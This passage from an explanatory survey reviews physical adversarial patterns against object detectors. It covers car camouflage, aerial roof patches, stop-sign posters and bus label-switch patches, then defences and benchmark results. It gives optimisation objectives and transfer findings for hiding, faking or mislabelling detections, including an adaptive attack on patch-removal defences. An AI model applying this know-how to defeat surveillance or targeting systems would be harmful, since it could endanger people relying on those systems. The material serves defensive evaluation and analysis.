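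Liang and colleagues' camouflage worked least well at ground level, where YOLOv3 still had an AP of 12.5. AP fell to 2.5 at 5 degrees and to zero from 15 degrees up. The researchers attribute this to the tyres, which are clearly visible from low down but mostly hidden from above. Distance made little difference between 5 and 15 metres, where AP ranged from 1.2 to 3.9. Fog, rain and night also made little difference. Among the weather and lighting conditions, the camouflage worked least well at noon, when AP was 5.3. Neither this test nor Lou and colleagues' covers a roadside camera that picks up cars 50 metres away. Lou and colleagues stopped at 20 metres.

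The last two rows matter to anyone who doesn't know which detector a supplier uses. GLIP and DINO are large general-purpose vision models, and the camouflage lowered their AP by about 26 and 16 points, respectively. Lou and colleagues say this effectively compromises such systems, but both models still found the car most of the time in a test where YOLOv3 almost entirely failed.

A low AP for "car" doesn't always mean that the detector reported nothing. Lou and colleagues count an incorrect detection as a successful evasion in their illustrated examples, and their loss lowers only the score of the correct class. Some of the cars behind these figures may therefore have been detected but given the wrong label. A log that records every class would still include these cars, but a search for cars would not return them.

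### Results on a model car

Both teams tested their patterns physically by printing them as stickers and putting them on 1:24 scale toy cars, whereas Swearingen painted his full-size Toyota and Russian forces painted stripes on full-size trucks. Liang and colleagues give their physical results only as a chart. They found that the camouflage worked less well in real conditions than in simulation, and that it again worked worst at low camera angles.

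Lou and colleagues photographed a scale model of an Audi from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to roughly 5 to 12 metres at full size, and took about 1,200 pictures per camouflage. They tested only YOLOv3, the detector they had designed the pattern against. The table shows its average precision (AP), with the simulated figure for comparison.

| Camouflage | Simulated car | Model car, average | Normal light | Strong light | Low light |
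|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 19.3 | 32.8 | 24.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Gradient calibration (2025) | 12.1 | 56.2 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 81.5 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 2.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 36.4 |

R-PGA nearly eliminated detection in simulation, but YOLOv3 still had an AP of 28.4 on the model car. Gradient calibration beat ACTIVE in simulation but did far worse than it on the model. Lighting seems to be the cause, because the two methods were almost equal in normal light and only gradient calibration lost most of its effect in strong and low light. Liang and colleagues had reported an AP of 1.9 at night for gradient calibration in their own simulation. The renderer they describe copies colours straight from the texture and has no term for illumination, which may be why the pattern failed when the real light changed.

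The gain from realistic rendering is harder to see here. R-PGA beat ACTIVE, which is three years older, by 4.4 points. Lou and colleagues call a 2025 successor to RAUCA their closest rival, at 34.5, but ACTIVE was closer by their own figures.

Tests on a toy car also leave out conditions that affect a full-size wrap, which has seams, gets dirty, passes the camera at speed and is seen through more air. These differences would probably make a pattern less effective, though none of the experiments measures by how much. The toy-car tests do support the conclusion that a well-made pattern can cause YOLOv3 to miss many detections in ordinary daylight, though a fair number will remain.

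### Patches and the view from the air

A camera overhead sees mostly the car's roof, which is fairly flat, and can't see the wheels. That removes two of the difficulties described above, so a single printed sheet may be enough. But the whole car may cover only a few thousand pixels in the image, and the sheet only some of those.

Armies have traditionally used nets to hide equipment from aircraft. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes early work by den Hollander and colleagues, who digitally added patches to aerial pictures and tested how the patches' size, position and number affected a YOLOv2 detector trained on such pictures. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches and tested them with full-size cars.

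Researchers adapted YOLOv3 to overhead pictures of cars and attacked it with two patch designs. One was a poster of 1,189 by 841 mm for the roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle. They tested the patches with three cars, filming a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They then divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it.

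With the roof poster, the cars on the side street kept between 20% and 34% of their scores. Results varied more in the car park: a blue car in the shade kept 21%, a grey one in the sun 51% and a white one in the sun 75%. Du and colleagues report reductions of 25% to 85%, although the largest average reduction they publish is about 80%.

A drop in objectness score causes a miss only if the score falls below the system's threshold. One car on the side street scored 0.914 without a pattern and 0.288 inside the strips. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would discard that box, and one with a threshold of 0.25 would log it. A car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 75% of its score ends at about 0.68, which both systems would log.

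The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had full access to the detector, and they optimised each pattern on photographs of the same street or car park where they later tested it. Someone hiding a car from an unknown drone at an unknown place has neither advantage.

In digital tests, the strips on the ground lowered the average score by 81%, against 71% for the roof poster. The poster did better outdoors, where two real cars in the sun on the side street kept 43% and 75% of their scores inside the strips, but only 25% and 29% under the poster. Woo and Lee (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. The strips work by changing the surroundings, so they have to lie in exactly the right place relative to the car, while a poster moves with the roof. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues for their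 physical figures, so the two papers amount to one outdoor experiment.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof patch pasted into pictures of the side street cut the detector's mean AP from 56.2 to 6.0, and a patch of random colours in the same place cut it to 20.0. Most of the loss thus came from simply covering the roof, perhaps because little else of a vehicle is visible from overhead.

In both papers, the researchers also added artificial snow, rain and fog to the training pictures and concluded that it didn't help. Woo and Lee's figures are mixed. With weather training, the roof patch cut the average score by 54% instead of 73%, but it did slightly better on mean AP, lowering it to 4.1 instead of 6.0. AP is closer to what a log would show, so weather training may have some value.

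### Altitude and the number of pixels

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) built the *EVD4UAV* benchmark to measure the effect of altitude. They flew a small drone over roads, car parks and residential streets in Ohio and California at 50, 70 and 90 metres, and labelled 90,886 vehicles in 6,284 images. They then trained three detectors on half of the images and digitally pasted patches onto the vehicles' roofs. The table gives each detector's average precision (AP) against a patch made to fool YOLOv8.

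| Altitude | Patch size in pixels | YOLOv8, no patch | YOLOv8 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 50 × 50 | 98.2 | 33.7 | 31.3 | 51.1 |
| 70 m | 40 × 40 | 98.9 | 10.0 | 53.9 | 68.5 |
| 90 m | 30 × 30 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

At 90 metres, YOLOv8 found unpatched cars as well as it did at 50, but the patch had lost most of its effect. A detector can apparently recognise a car from fewer pixels than an adversarial pattern needs to disrupt it. However, the patch reduced YOLOv8's performance most at 70 metres, and Sun and colleagues don't explain why. When they shrank the patch from 30 × 30 pixels to 20 × 20 at 90 metres, YOLOv8's AP recovered to 98.6. At 50 metres, a 30 × 30 patch left it at 84.2.

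The number of pixels on the roof is therefore a better guide than altitude to whether the patch will work. A drone with a longer lens can fly higher and still record the same detail, so the patch should work about as well as it did at the lower altitude. Anyone relying on the detector faces a trade-off, because a sharper picture shows a human observer more but also gives the patch more pixels with which to fool the detector.

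Against an unknown detector, the results are less consistent. Sun and colleagues tried two black-box methods that used no detector. One adjusted the patch until CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, scored "boat" as a better description than "vehicle". Neither method lowered YOLOv8's AP below 83 at any altitude. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports drops in AP of up to 87.86% with access to the detector and up to 85.48% without it, including with patches that lie beside the target. Those are the best cases, and the paper's physical tests used scaled-down scenes. The YOLOv8 patch in the table shows that a patch can transfer well between detectors when the car is large in the picture and poorly when it is small.

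Aircraft on the ground are another likely target, and they have more surface area than a car. *ColorFD* (2026) describes a black-box method that uses patches of plain colour, which are easier to make than a detailed print. The researchers cut patches from coloured paper and put them on four alloy model aircraft, including a B777 and an A380. YOLOv5u no longer detected any of them, even though the paper's colours differed slightly from those on the screen. The camera stayed at one position and angle, so the test doesn't show whether the patches would work from another height or direction.

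## False objects and wrong labels

The patterns on clothing and cars described so far leave gaps in the log, but other patterns add false information to it. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign. A class-swapping attack makes it mislabel a real object, so that a car is logged as a bus. *Connecting the Dots* (2020), a paper on recognising such attacks, treated hiding, appearing and wrong categories as separate problems, and they damage different parts of the evidence.

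### Raising a score

A hiding pattern has to suppress every candidate box on a person, but an appearing pattern needs only one box above the threshold. An appearing pattern is still difficult to make because there is no real object underneath, so the pattern has to supply everything the detector associates with the object.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, made a poster that detectors reported as a stop sign. Their objective was:

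minimise over P: 1 − Cₙ + β · Σⱼ (pₙⱼ − yⱼ)²

- P is the pattern on the poster.
- n is the candidate box at the poster's place in the image. Software works it out again for every image, because the poster's position changes.
- Cₙ is that box's objectness score.
- pₙⱼ is the probability it gives to class j.
- yⱼ is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for every other class.
- β sets how much the class counts relative to objectness.

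Suppose β is 1 and the detector gives a blank poster an objectness of 0.1, a probability of 0.2 for "stop sign" and 0.5 for "kite". The total is 0.9 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 1.79, and the confidence for "stop sign" is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the optimiser changes the three values to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.02, the total falls to about 0.10 and the confidence rises to 0.86, enough to pass almost any threshold.

A poster also has to work both far away and close up. YOLOv3 detects objects at three scales and reports whatever it finds at any of them. Zhao and colleagues targeted only the part that detects small objects, which relies on fewer pixels and is easier to fool. From far away, the whole poster counts as a small object, but from close up only its centre does, so they nested a pattern for the centre inside one for the whole poster.

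### A poster logged as a stop sign

Zhao and colleagues printed the poster at 60 by 60 cm and filmed it with phone cameras. On a cloudy day, the attack succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested up to 60 degrees. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. In bright sun it fell quickly beyond 15 metres, which the researchers attribute to reflections. When they put the poster on a stick beside a road and filmed it from a car driving at 6 or 30 km/h, the rate was between 63% and 81%.

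The poster worked best at short range and from the front. A person can also most easily see that the "sign" is a poster in those frames, so checking the footage is an effective remedy if somebody does it before the system acts. There is no time to check before a self-driving car brakes for a false sign.

The poster was made for YOLOv3, but in outdoor video it also fooled Faster R-CNN in 48.2% of frames, Mask R-CNN in 56.2% and SSD in 8.4%. Stickers that hid a real stop sign from YOLOv3 fooled Mask R-CNN in only about 9% of frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real one hard to hide and a false one easy to create. If so, a buyer who chooses a detector for its high recall may get fewer misses but more false objects.

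### False people

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, has an appendix on a patch meant to make a detector report a person. The researchers applied Zhao and colleagues' method to YOLOv2 and pasted the patch at random places into photographs without people. They measured the detectors' average precision (AP) for "person" on the patches, so a high AP means the attack worked. The results also cover four defences that look for a patch and blank it out.

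| Detector | No defence | Adyolo | Zmask | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 35.4 | 35.1 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.6 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | 3.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The patch was far from reliable even against the detector it was made for, and it barely worked on Mask R-CNN, which the stop-sign poster had fooled in more than half of the frames. The tests differ too much for a clean comparison, but the kind of object may be part of the reason. In simulations for *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) found that an adversarial texture pushed AP for the correct class below 50 in 8 of 10 tests on buses but only 1 of 10 on pedestrians. They think detectors recognise pedestrians largely by their outline, which a texture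 can hardly change. A square patch can't supply that outline either.

Adyolo failed because the detector it uses to find patches can also recognise pedestrians, and mistook the patch for a person. Zheng and colleagues write that only Adyolo was worse than no defence, but by their own figures Zmask quadrupled the score on SSD. The zeros for PAD and NutNet need a caveat because the photographs contained no people, so a defence that blanked out half of every image might have scored just as well. In the benchmark's physical tests, PAD was prone to mistaking people for patches.

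### Swapping one class for another

Some traffic lights could use detectors to give buses and emergency vehicles priority. Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, designed a patch for a car's bonnet that would make such a system report a bus. Their objective combines two aims:

minimise over P: λ · D + (1 − λ) · T + μ · TV(P)

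- D is the average of −ln(1 − s_car) over the boxes that the detector still labels "car". It falls as the car score, s_car, falls.
- T is the average of −ln(s_bus) over all candidate boxes that closely overlap the car, whatever their label. It falls as the bus score, s_bus, rises.
- λ is 0.2, so raising the bus score counts four times as much as lowering the car score.
- TV(P) is the smoothness term from the clothing attacks, and μ is its weight.

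The uneven weighting prevents the label swap from becoming a missed detection. For a box with a car score of 0.9 and a bus score of 0.1, D and T are both about 2.3. If the car score dropped to 0.1 before the bus score rose, no class would have a high score and the system would discard the box.

A car can also end up with two labels. YOLO removes duplicate boxes only within a class, so a "car" box and a "bus" box on the same vehicle can both survive. Shapira and colleagues call this a double detection. They reduced double detections by optimising the patch over all the overlapping boxes before the detector removes duplicates. When they used only the boxes still labelled "car", the patch switched the labels of 55.3% of cars instead of 94.6%, and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

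The researchers pasted the patch onto cars in video from three road cameras. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector labelled between 88% and 94.6% of the cars as buses, compared with 4% to 13% for a patch of random colours. A version aimed at "truck" switched the label of 88.9% of the cars. The researchers then printed the bus patch on paper, put it on two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed them driving towards the camera. The printed patch switched the label in 95.9% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a random patch.

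The patch made for YOLOv5 switched the labels of only about 10% of cars when the detector was YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, and 47.8% when it was Faster R-CNN. A patch made against all three YOLO versions together switched 78% to 88% with each of them and 56.9% with Faster R-CNN, which was not used to design it. An attacker who knows only that a system uses one of a few common models may therefore need just one patch.

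A double detection, in which one object gets both a "bus" and a "car" box, is a useful warning for an investigator because a real bus should rarely get both. With the three-version patch, Faster R-CNN gave both labels to 45.3% of the cars. Investigators would miss this warning if the logging software stored only the higher-scoring label.

More recent experiments often show little about wrong labels because, like Lou and colleagues' camouflage tests, they count them together with misses. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which attacks detectors through 3D models made by Gaussian splatting, disguised cars as grass with 65.4% success and stop signs as clocks with 58.6%, but success means only that the detector no longer reports a car or a stop sign. Phute and colleagues measure AP for the correct class, which also doesn't separate wrong labels from misses. Their texture cut a simulated car's AP to 0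 in all nine weather conditions from one fixed camera position, but AP was between 76 and 95 when the camera flew over or circled the car. A wrong label may be as hard to sustain for a whole pass as a miss.

### When a rule acts on the class

A wrong label can cause an action that a missed detection would not. For example, a traffic system that logs a car as a bus may hold the lights green, but if it misses the car, the lights follow their normal cycle.

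The stakes are much higher in targeting. Suppose software on a drone nominates military trucks for attack and ignores buses. If it labels a military truck as a bus, it doesn't nominate the truck, just as if it had missed it. If it misses a bus, nobody attacks it. But if it labels a bus as a military truck, it nominates civilians for attack, and their safety then depends on how well someone verifies the target.

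The two error rates therefore can't be compared directly. If 2,000 buses pass the drone in a month, a miss rate of 5% leaves 100 of them out of the log and harms no one under this rule. Mislabeling only 0.5% of them as "military truck" puts ten buses on the list. A single accuracy figure that treats both errors alike would make the system that mislabels ten buses look better than the one that misses 100.

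None of the class-swapping experiments tested this case. They used general-purpose detectors, which have classes for cars, buses and trucks but none for military vehicles. A military system would have its own classes and training images. The side hiding a truck has a reason to make the software label it a bus. Making a bus look like a military truck would require access to the bus and a wish to see it attacked, so ordinary error is probably the more common cause of that mistake.

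### Posters, decoys and ordinary false alarms

An optimised pattern, a physical decoy and an ordinary false alarm can all produce the same log entry, with a class, a bounding box and a score, but they look different in the footage.

A reviewer who opens the image of an optimised pattern sees a poster on a stick or a strange print on a bonnet. They can usually recognise it if the picture is large enough and they look at the object before reading the label. A small thumbnail captioned "person" is more likely to mislead them, especially as some patches designed to trigger false detections resemble the objects they imitate.

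A physical decoy is an object built to look like the real thing, such as the inflatable tanks that armies used in the Second World War. It fools the reviewer as well as the detector, so looking at the same picture again may not help. Searching for adversarial patterns may not help either, because a decoy doesn't need them. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as whether the tank moves, leaves tracks or gives off heat.

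Ordinary false alarms come from things like bushes, shadows and shop mannequins. A reviewer can normally see at once that nobody is there, and often why the software made the mistake. Because nobody plans these errors, an operator can estimate their frequency by checking every report from a few ordinary weeks. That estimate doesn't cover patterns and decoys, which people use when and where they want a false report.

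Reviewing alerts also takes time. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that attacks can flood surveillance systems with ghost detections and distract the operators. If checking an alert takes 20 seconds, one person can check 180 an hour. A poster that causes a false detection in three frames out of four could set off a new alert each time the detection returns, unless the software groups the alerts. An operator who has dismissed a hundred such alerts may well dismiss a real intruder at the same spot.

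### Which part of the log each attack weakens

Hiding attacks, which *DetectorGuard* (2021) also calls false-negative attacks, make a detector miss objects that are present. If someone may have been wearing an adversarial pattern, an empty log is weaker evidence that nobody came. Positive reports, such as a log entry for a person at the door, are barely affected, because a pattern that suppresses boxes gives no reason to doubt a box the detector did draw.

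Appearing attacks and wrong labels weaken positive reports. A "person" in the log may be a poster, and a "bus" may be another vehicle whose label someone altered. The absence of a report keeps most of its value as evidence under appearing attacks, because adding a false person doesn't usually remove a real one. How much value a report or its absence loses also depends on how likely such an attack is.

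Hiding attacks have more physical evidence, including the outdoor tests on people and full-size cars and Swearingen's demonstration with his Toyota, though the effect of the stripes on Russian trucks is unknown. The strongest evidence for appearing attacks is a roadside test with a stop sign, which Zhao and colleagues staged themselves. The false-person test was purely digital. The evidence for wrong labels is Shapira and colleagues' experiment with toy cars and a short video of a real car, without a success rate. None of these experiments shows an attacker using false objects or wrong labels against a system in service, though decoys have a long military history.

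Some errors undermine both positive reports and silence as evidence. *DPatch* (2018) describes a patch of 40 by 40 pixels that made a detector report only the patch and ignore every real object in the image, although the researchers inserted the patch digitally. Wrong labels can also weaken both kinds of evidence. If a detector logs a military truck as a bus, the report of a bus is wrong, and so is the conclusion that no military truck passed.

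## Defences that retrain the detector or remove the pattern

Developers protect detectors from adversarial patterns in two main ways. They can train the detector on attacked images until the patterns lose much of their effect, or add software that finds the pattern and blanks it out before the detector runs. Both methods help in tests, though less when the attacker knows about the defence, and neither comes with a proof that it will stop an attack.

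### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the detector and correcting it. Software attacks a training photograph, adjusts the weights so that the detector finds the objects anyway, and then attacks the updated detector. The objective is:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

- θ stands for the weights of the detector f.
- x is a training photograph, and y gives the correct boxes and labels.
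- δ is the change that the attack makes to the photograph, within set limits.
- L is the detector's error, which is high when it misses or mislabels an object.
- E averages over the photographs.

Retraining a detector this way takes a lot of computing because it requires generating attacks to train on. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual method took 49.4 hours of computing to make a single patch. Its faster method made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, though these hid objects somewhat less often (60.0% against 66.9%). The number of patches matters because those made the usual way tend to exploit the same few weaknesses, so a detector trained on them may still fail when a patch has a different position or angle.

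PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids optimising finished patches. For each training image, the software does the following:

1. It picks a random place for a square inside each object's box, usually near the centre. The square's side is 28% of the box's diagonal, so a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high gets a square of about 63 pixels. Each object has only a 50% chance of getting one, so that the detector also trains on ordinary objects.
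2. It divides the square into 64 tiles, calculates how strongly the detector's error responds to the pixels in each tile, and keeps the 32 most sensitive ones.
3. It changes the pixels in those tiles by up to 64 of the 255 brightness steps, and every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps, which a person wouldn't notice.
4. It calculates the error on the altered image and uses that one calculation both to adjust the weights and to strengthen the attack for the next round.

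The last step keeps training time down. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an older method that uses only the faint noise.

The noise was essential. A detector trained on the square patches alone had an AP of 35.4 against the Leuven patch, no better than the 37.3 of an unprotected detector. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8, and selecting the sensitive tiles raised it to 77.6. Larger patches could not replace the noise, and in a version with 16 tiles, doubling the square's side lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from the picture, whereas faint noise can cover a whole body and leave it recognisable.

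### How far the training carries over

PBCAT's training images contained no adversarial clothing, so two clothing textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, test whether its protection extends to new attacks. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. Li and colleagues attacked each defence with full knowledge of how it worked. The defences SAC and Jedi remove the pattern.

| Defence | Photographs, no pattern | Leuven patch | Simulated people, no pattern | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
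|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Retraining lowered the detector's score by 0.8 points on ordinary photographs of people, but the retrained detector did better than the original on simulated people. Li and colleagues describe the loss on clean images as slight. These figures cover only people, not cars or bags.

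This test also counts a badly fitting box as a miss, so an AP near zero doesn't mean the log would be empty. The gap between 0.2 and 60.2 may therefore overstate how many more people would be logged.

The protection also varies between detectors. The same training gave FCOS, a one-stage detector, an AP of 55.1 against AdvTexture but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a newer design, scored 16.8 against AdvTexture and 56.8 against AdvCaT. Li and colleagues didn't train any YOLO model, although many of the attacks described above targeted that family. Their method starts from a network already trained adversarially on a large image collection, and they had none that fits YOLO.

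Some attacks still worked. On a more varied set of photographs, Li and colleagues optimised a separate patch for every object, covering 1% to 5% of its box. AP for people was 34.5 with PBCAT and 17.5 without it. Such a patch would be hard to use outdoors because it is optimised for a single photograph.

For a physical test, the researchers got four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing from the designers of those patterns and ran the detector on them. It found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no detection rate. The clothes also predate PBCAT, so they were not designed to beat it.

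An attacker can make a new pattern against the retrained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeated this cycle of attack and retraining with YOLOv10. Patterns from later rounds degraded detection more than those from the first, and detectors from later rounds resisted attack better. But against a pattern from a still later round, a retrained detector recovered only part of its normal performance.

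### Finding the pattern and blanking it out

Removal defences clean the detector's input and leave its weights unchanged. Software masks the suspect pixels, fills them with black or grey, and passes the picture to the detector. If a person holds a patch in front of their chest, the detector can often still recognise them from their head, arms and legs after the patch is blanked out. The hard part is deciding which pixels to remove. The choice of filling made only small differences in the benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, where black worked better than grey and reconstructing the missing background gave mixed results.

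*PAD* (2024) looks for areas that differ from their surroundings in content or image quality, because a patch is made separately from the scene. It produces a heat map, keeps the areas above a threshold, deletes isolated specks and closes small gaps. In an image 416 pixels wide, deleting specks removes anything narrower than about 10 pixels. Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model that divides images into regions, supplies the regions' outlines. A person standing alone on an empty street also differs from the surroundings, which may be why PAD sometimes masks people.

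NutNet uses an autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Its developers trained it to rebuild ordinary images well and everything else badly. It splits a camera image into blocks, rebuilds them, and masks areas where the copy differs too much from the original. In an invented example with an error limit of 0.05, it would keep pavement with an error of 0.02 and mask a patch with an error of 0.15. This method doesn't require examples of patches, but an unusual object can also have a high error and be masked.

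Jedi uses texture statistics. For each small window of the image, it calculates the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have brightness i. A window of 64 pixels has an entropy of 0 if all the pixels are the same shade, 1 if half are black and half white, and 6 if no two are alike. Optimised patterns tend to crowd many shades into a small area, so Jedi flags windows with high entropy. An autoencoder then extends the flagged windows to the likely outline of the patch. Gravel, leaves and a floral dress can also have high entropy.

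A related defence, LGS, looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the smoothness term in the attacker's objective already discourages. In digital tests for *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, LGS and Jedi were both less effective against smooth-textured patches.

When patterned clothing covers the whole body, software that masks the pattern perfectly also masks most of the person. Li and colleagues tested ten defences other than adversarial training against AdvTexture and AdvCaT, and none reached an AP above 6.0.

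### Nine removal defences in one benchmark

Developers usually test a defence on their own choice of attacks, so the results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues built a common test with 11 defences, 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Eight of the methods produced one pattern for each detector, and the other five produced six more between them, for a total of 94. The researchers pasted each pattern into 1,000 photographs, making 94,000 images. The methods include those behind the Leuven patch, AdvTexture, the sweatshirts of Wu and colleagues and the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues.

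Two of the 11 defences come with a mathematical guarantee and are covered in the next section. The table lists the other nine, with the mean AP for people under hiding attacks, the lowest AP for any combination of detector and pattern in the main test, the AP on photographs without patterns, and the approximate time per image. Without a defence, the mean AP under attack was 30.74 and the AP on photographs without patterns was 92.70.

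| Defence | How it finds the pattern | Mean AP | Worst AP | AP without patterns | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained on patches | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 |
| LGS | Texture statistics | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.8 |
| Adyolo | Detector with a "patch" class | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
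| SAC | Segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | Texture statistics | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | Unusual activity inside the network | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 |

The best three defences have almost the same mean, but their worst cases differ by up to 15 points. For someone who faces one determined evader, the worst case is the better guide, because the evader will choose the pattern that works. However, SAC's AP was 4.17 against the sweatshirt pattern and Adyolo's was 8.19 against the T-shirt pattern, both well below their worst cases in the table, so the main test evidently left those two patterns out.

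A defence that works well on average can also make a particular detector worse. YOLOv7 was fairly resistant without any defence, with an AP of 65.14 under attack. Adding NutNet, the best defence overall, lowered that to 63.66. NutNet also cut YOLOv7's AP on clean photographs from 95.58 to 87.20, apparently because it masked parts of ordinary scenes.

The loss of accuracy on clean images affects every ordinary passer-by, while the gain is limited to people who wear a pattern. In an invented example, a defence lowers recall from 95% to 93% for ordinary passers-by and raises it from 30% to 75% for wearers. If 100,000 people pass the camera and ten of them wear a pattern, the system finds four or five more wearers and misses about 2,000 more ordinary people. An operator searching for evaders may accept that, but the system is now worse for an investigator who wants to know whether a particular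 person in plain clothes came past.

A defence's speed limits where it can be used. At 25 frames a second, a camera delivers a new frame every 0.04 seconds, and even SAC, the fastest defence, barely keeps up with one camera on the benchmark's hardware. PAD takes about half a minute per image, so it would need over two hours for ten seconds of video. It could still be used to re-examine a short piece of archived footage if someone suspects the detector missed something.

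Zheng and colleagues also measured how accurately each defence located the patches, and found that this poorly predicted protection. NAPGuard located them best, but NutNet allowed the fewest successful attacks. A buyer therefore needs to know how many people the detector finds after the defence is applied, rather than how many patches the supplier's software finds.

### Natural-looking patterns and the undefended baseline

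Most of the defences had trouble with patterns that resemble ordinary pictures. The table compares four patterns from the benchmark. The dog picture comes from the 2021 method that uses an image generator, and the Pomeranian comes from *Diffusion to Confusion*.

| Pattern | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
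| AdvTexture | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 68.20 | 80.16 |
| Dog picture | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| Pomeranian | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

SAC made no difference against the two dog patterns, and its masks overlapped them by about 1% or less. But those patterns were weaker attacks, since the undefended detectors still had an AP above 70. NutNet ended with a higher score against each dog than against the Leuven patch. These defences recover little of the performance lost to the dog patterns, but those patterns cause a much smaller loss than the Leuven patch does.

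Earlier researchers thought that natural-looking patches escape detection because they contain less fine, noisy detail. Zheng and colleagues measured that detail and found little difference between natural-looking patches and other patches. They think the defences have learned what typical patches look like, and patches that look like dog pictures don't match. If they are right, a defence could fail against any new style of pattern, even a garish one.

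The breakdown by pattern also raises a question about the benchmark's headline result. Zheng and colleagues list AP for five patterns, the four above and one more. It averages 51.9 without a defence and 76.5 with NutNet, which is almost exactly NutNet's overall mean. The undefended overall mean of 30.74 can't come from the same eight patterns per detector, because the five listed APs already add up to more than eight times 30.74. If the breakdown covers all 11 detectors, the best defence gained about 25 points, not the 46 that the main table implies.

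### More varied training and a test with a phone

Since the defences depended on familiar patterns, Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on part of their own collection. AP rose by 15.09 points on average, with gains of about 10 points on the attack methods included in the training data and about 29 on the sweatshirt and T-shirt patterns, which were not included. SAC improved most, from 4.17 to 71.29 on the sweatshirt pattern, while Adyolo rose only from 18.29 to 22.36. Retraining on narrow data can make a defence worse. When the researchers retrained NAPGuard on an older collection of 60 patches, its AP on the sweatshirt pattern fell from 52.21 to 43.85. A supplier's statement that it has retrained on adversarial patches therefore means little unless the supplier says how many kinds it used.

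For the benchmark's physical test, the researchers printed 30 patterns as patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles up to 90 degrees to either side and at five light levels. Without a defence, AP rose from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back, so the patterns worked less well at a distance, as in the clothing experiments. The defences did worst within about 30 degrees of the front, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles, and they improved in brighter light. A camera facing an entrance mostly films people from the front, so the average over all angles overstates how well a defence would work there.

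Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on this test too, except PAD, which several others overtook. The test has only 540 frames, or 18 per pattern, and most of its results appear only in a chart. It also uses flat patches, and Zheng and colleagues leave patterns printed on clothes and cars to future work.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but nothing about the software in front of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both. If the defence is a neural network whose calculations software can trace backwards, the attacker only needs to add a term to the objective:

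minimise over P: H(P) + α · M(P)

H(P) is high when the detector still finds the person, M(P) is high when the defence marks the pattern as a patch, and α sets the balance between them. The optimiser searches for a pattern that hides its wearer without triggering the defence.

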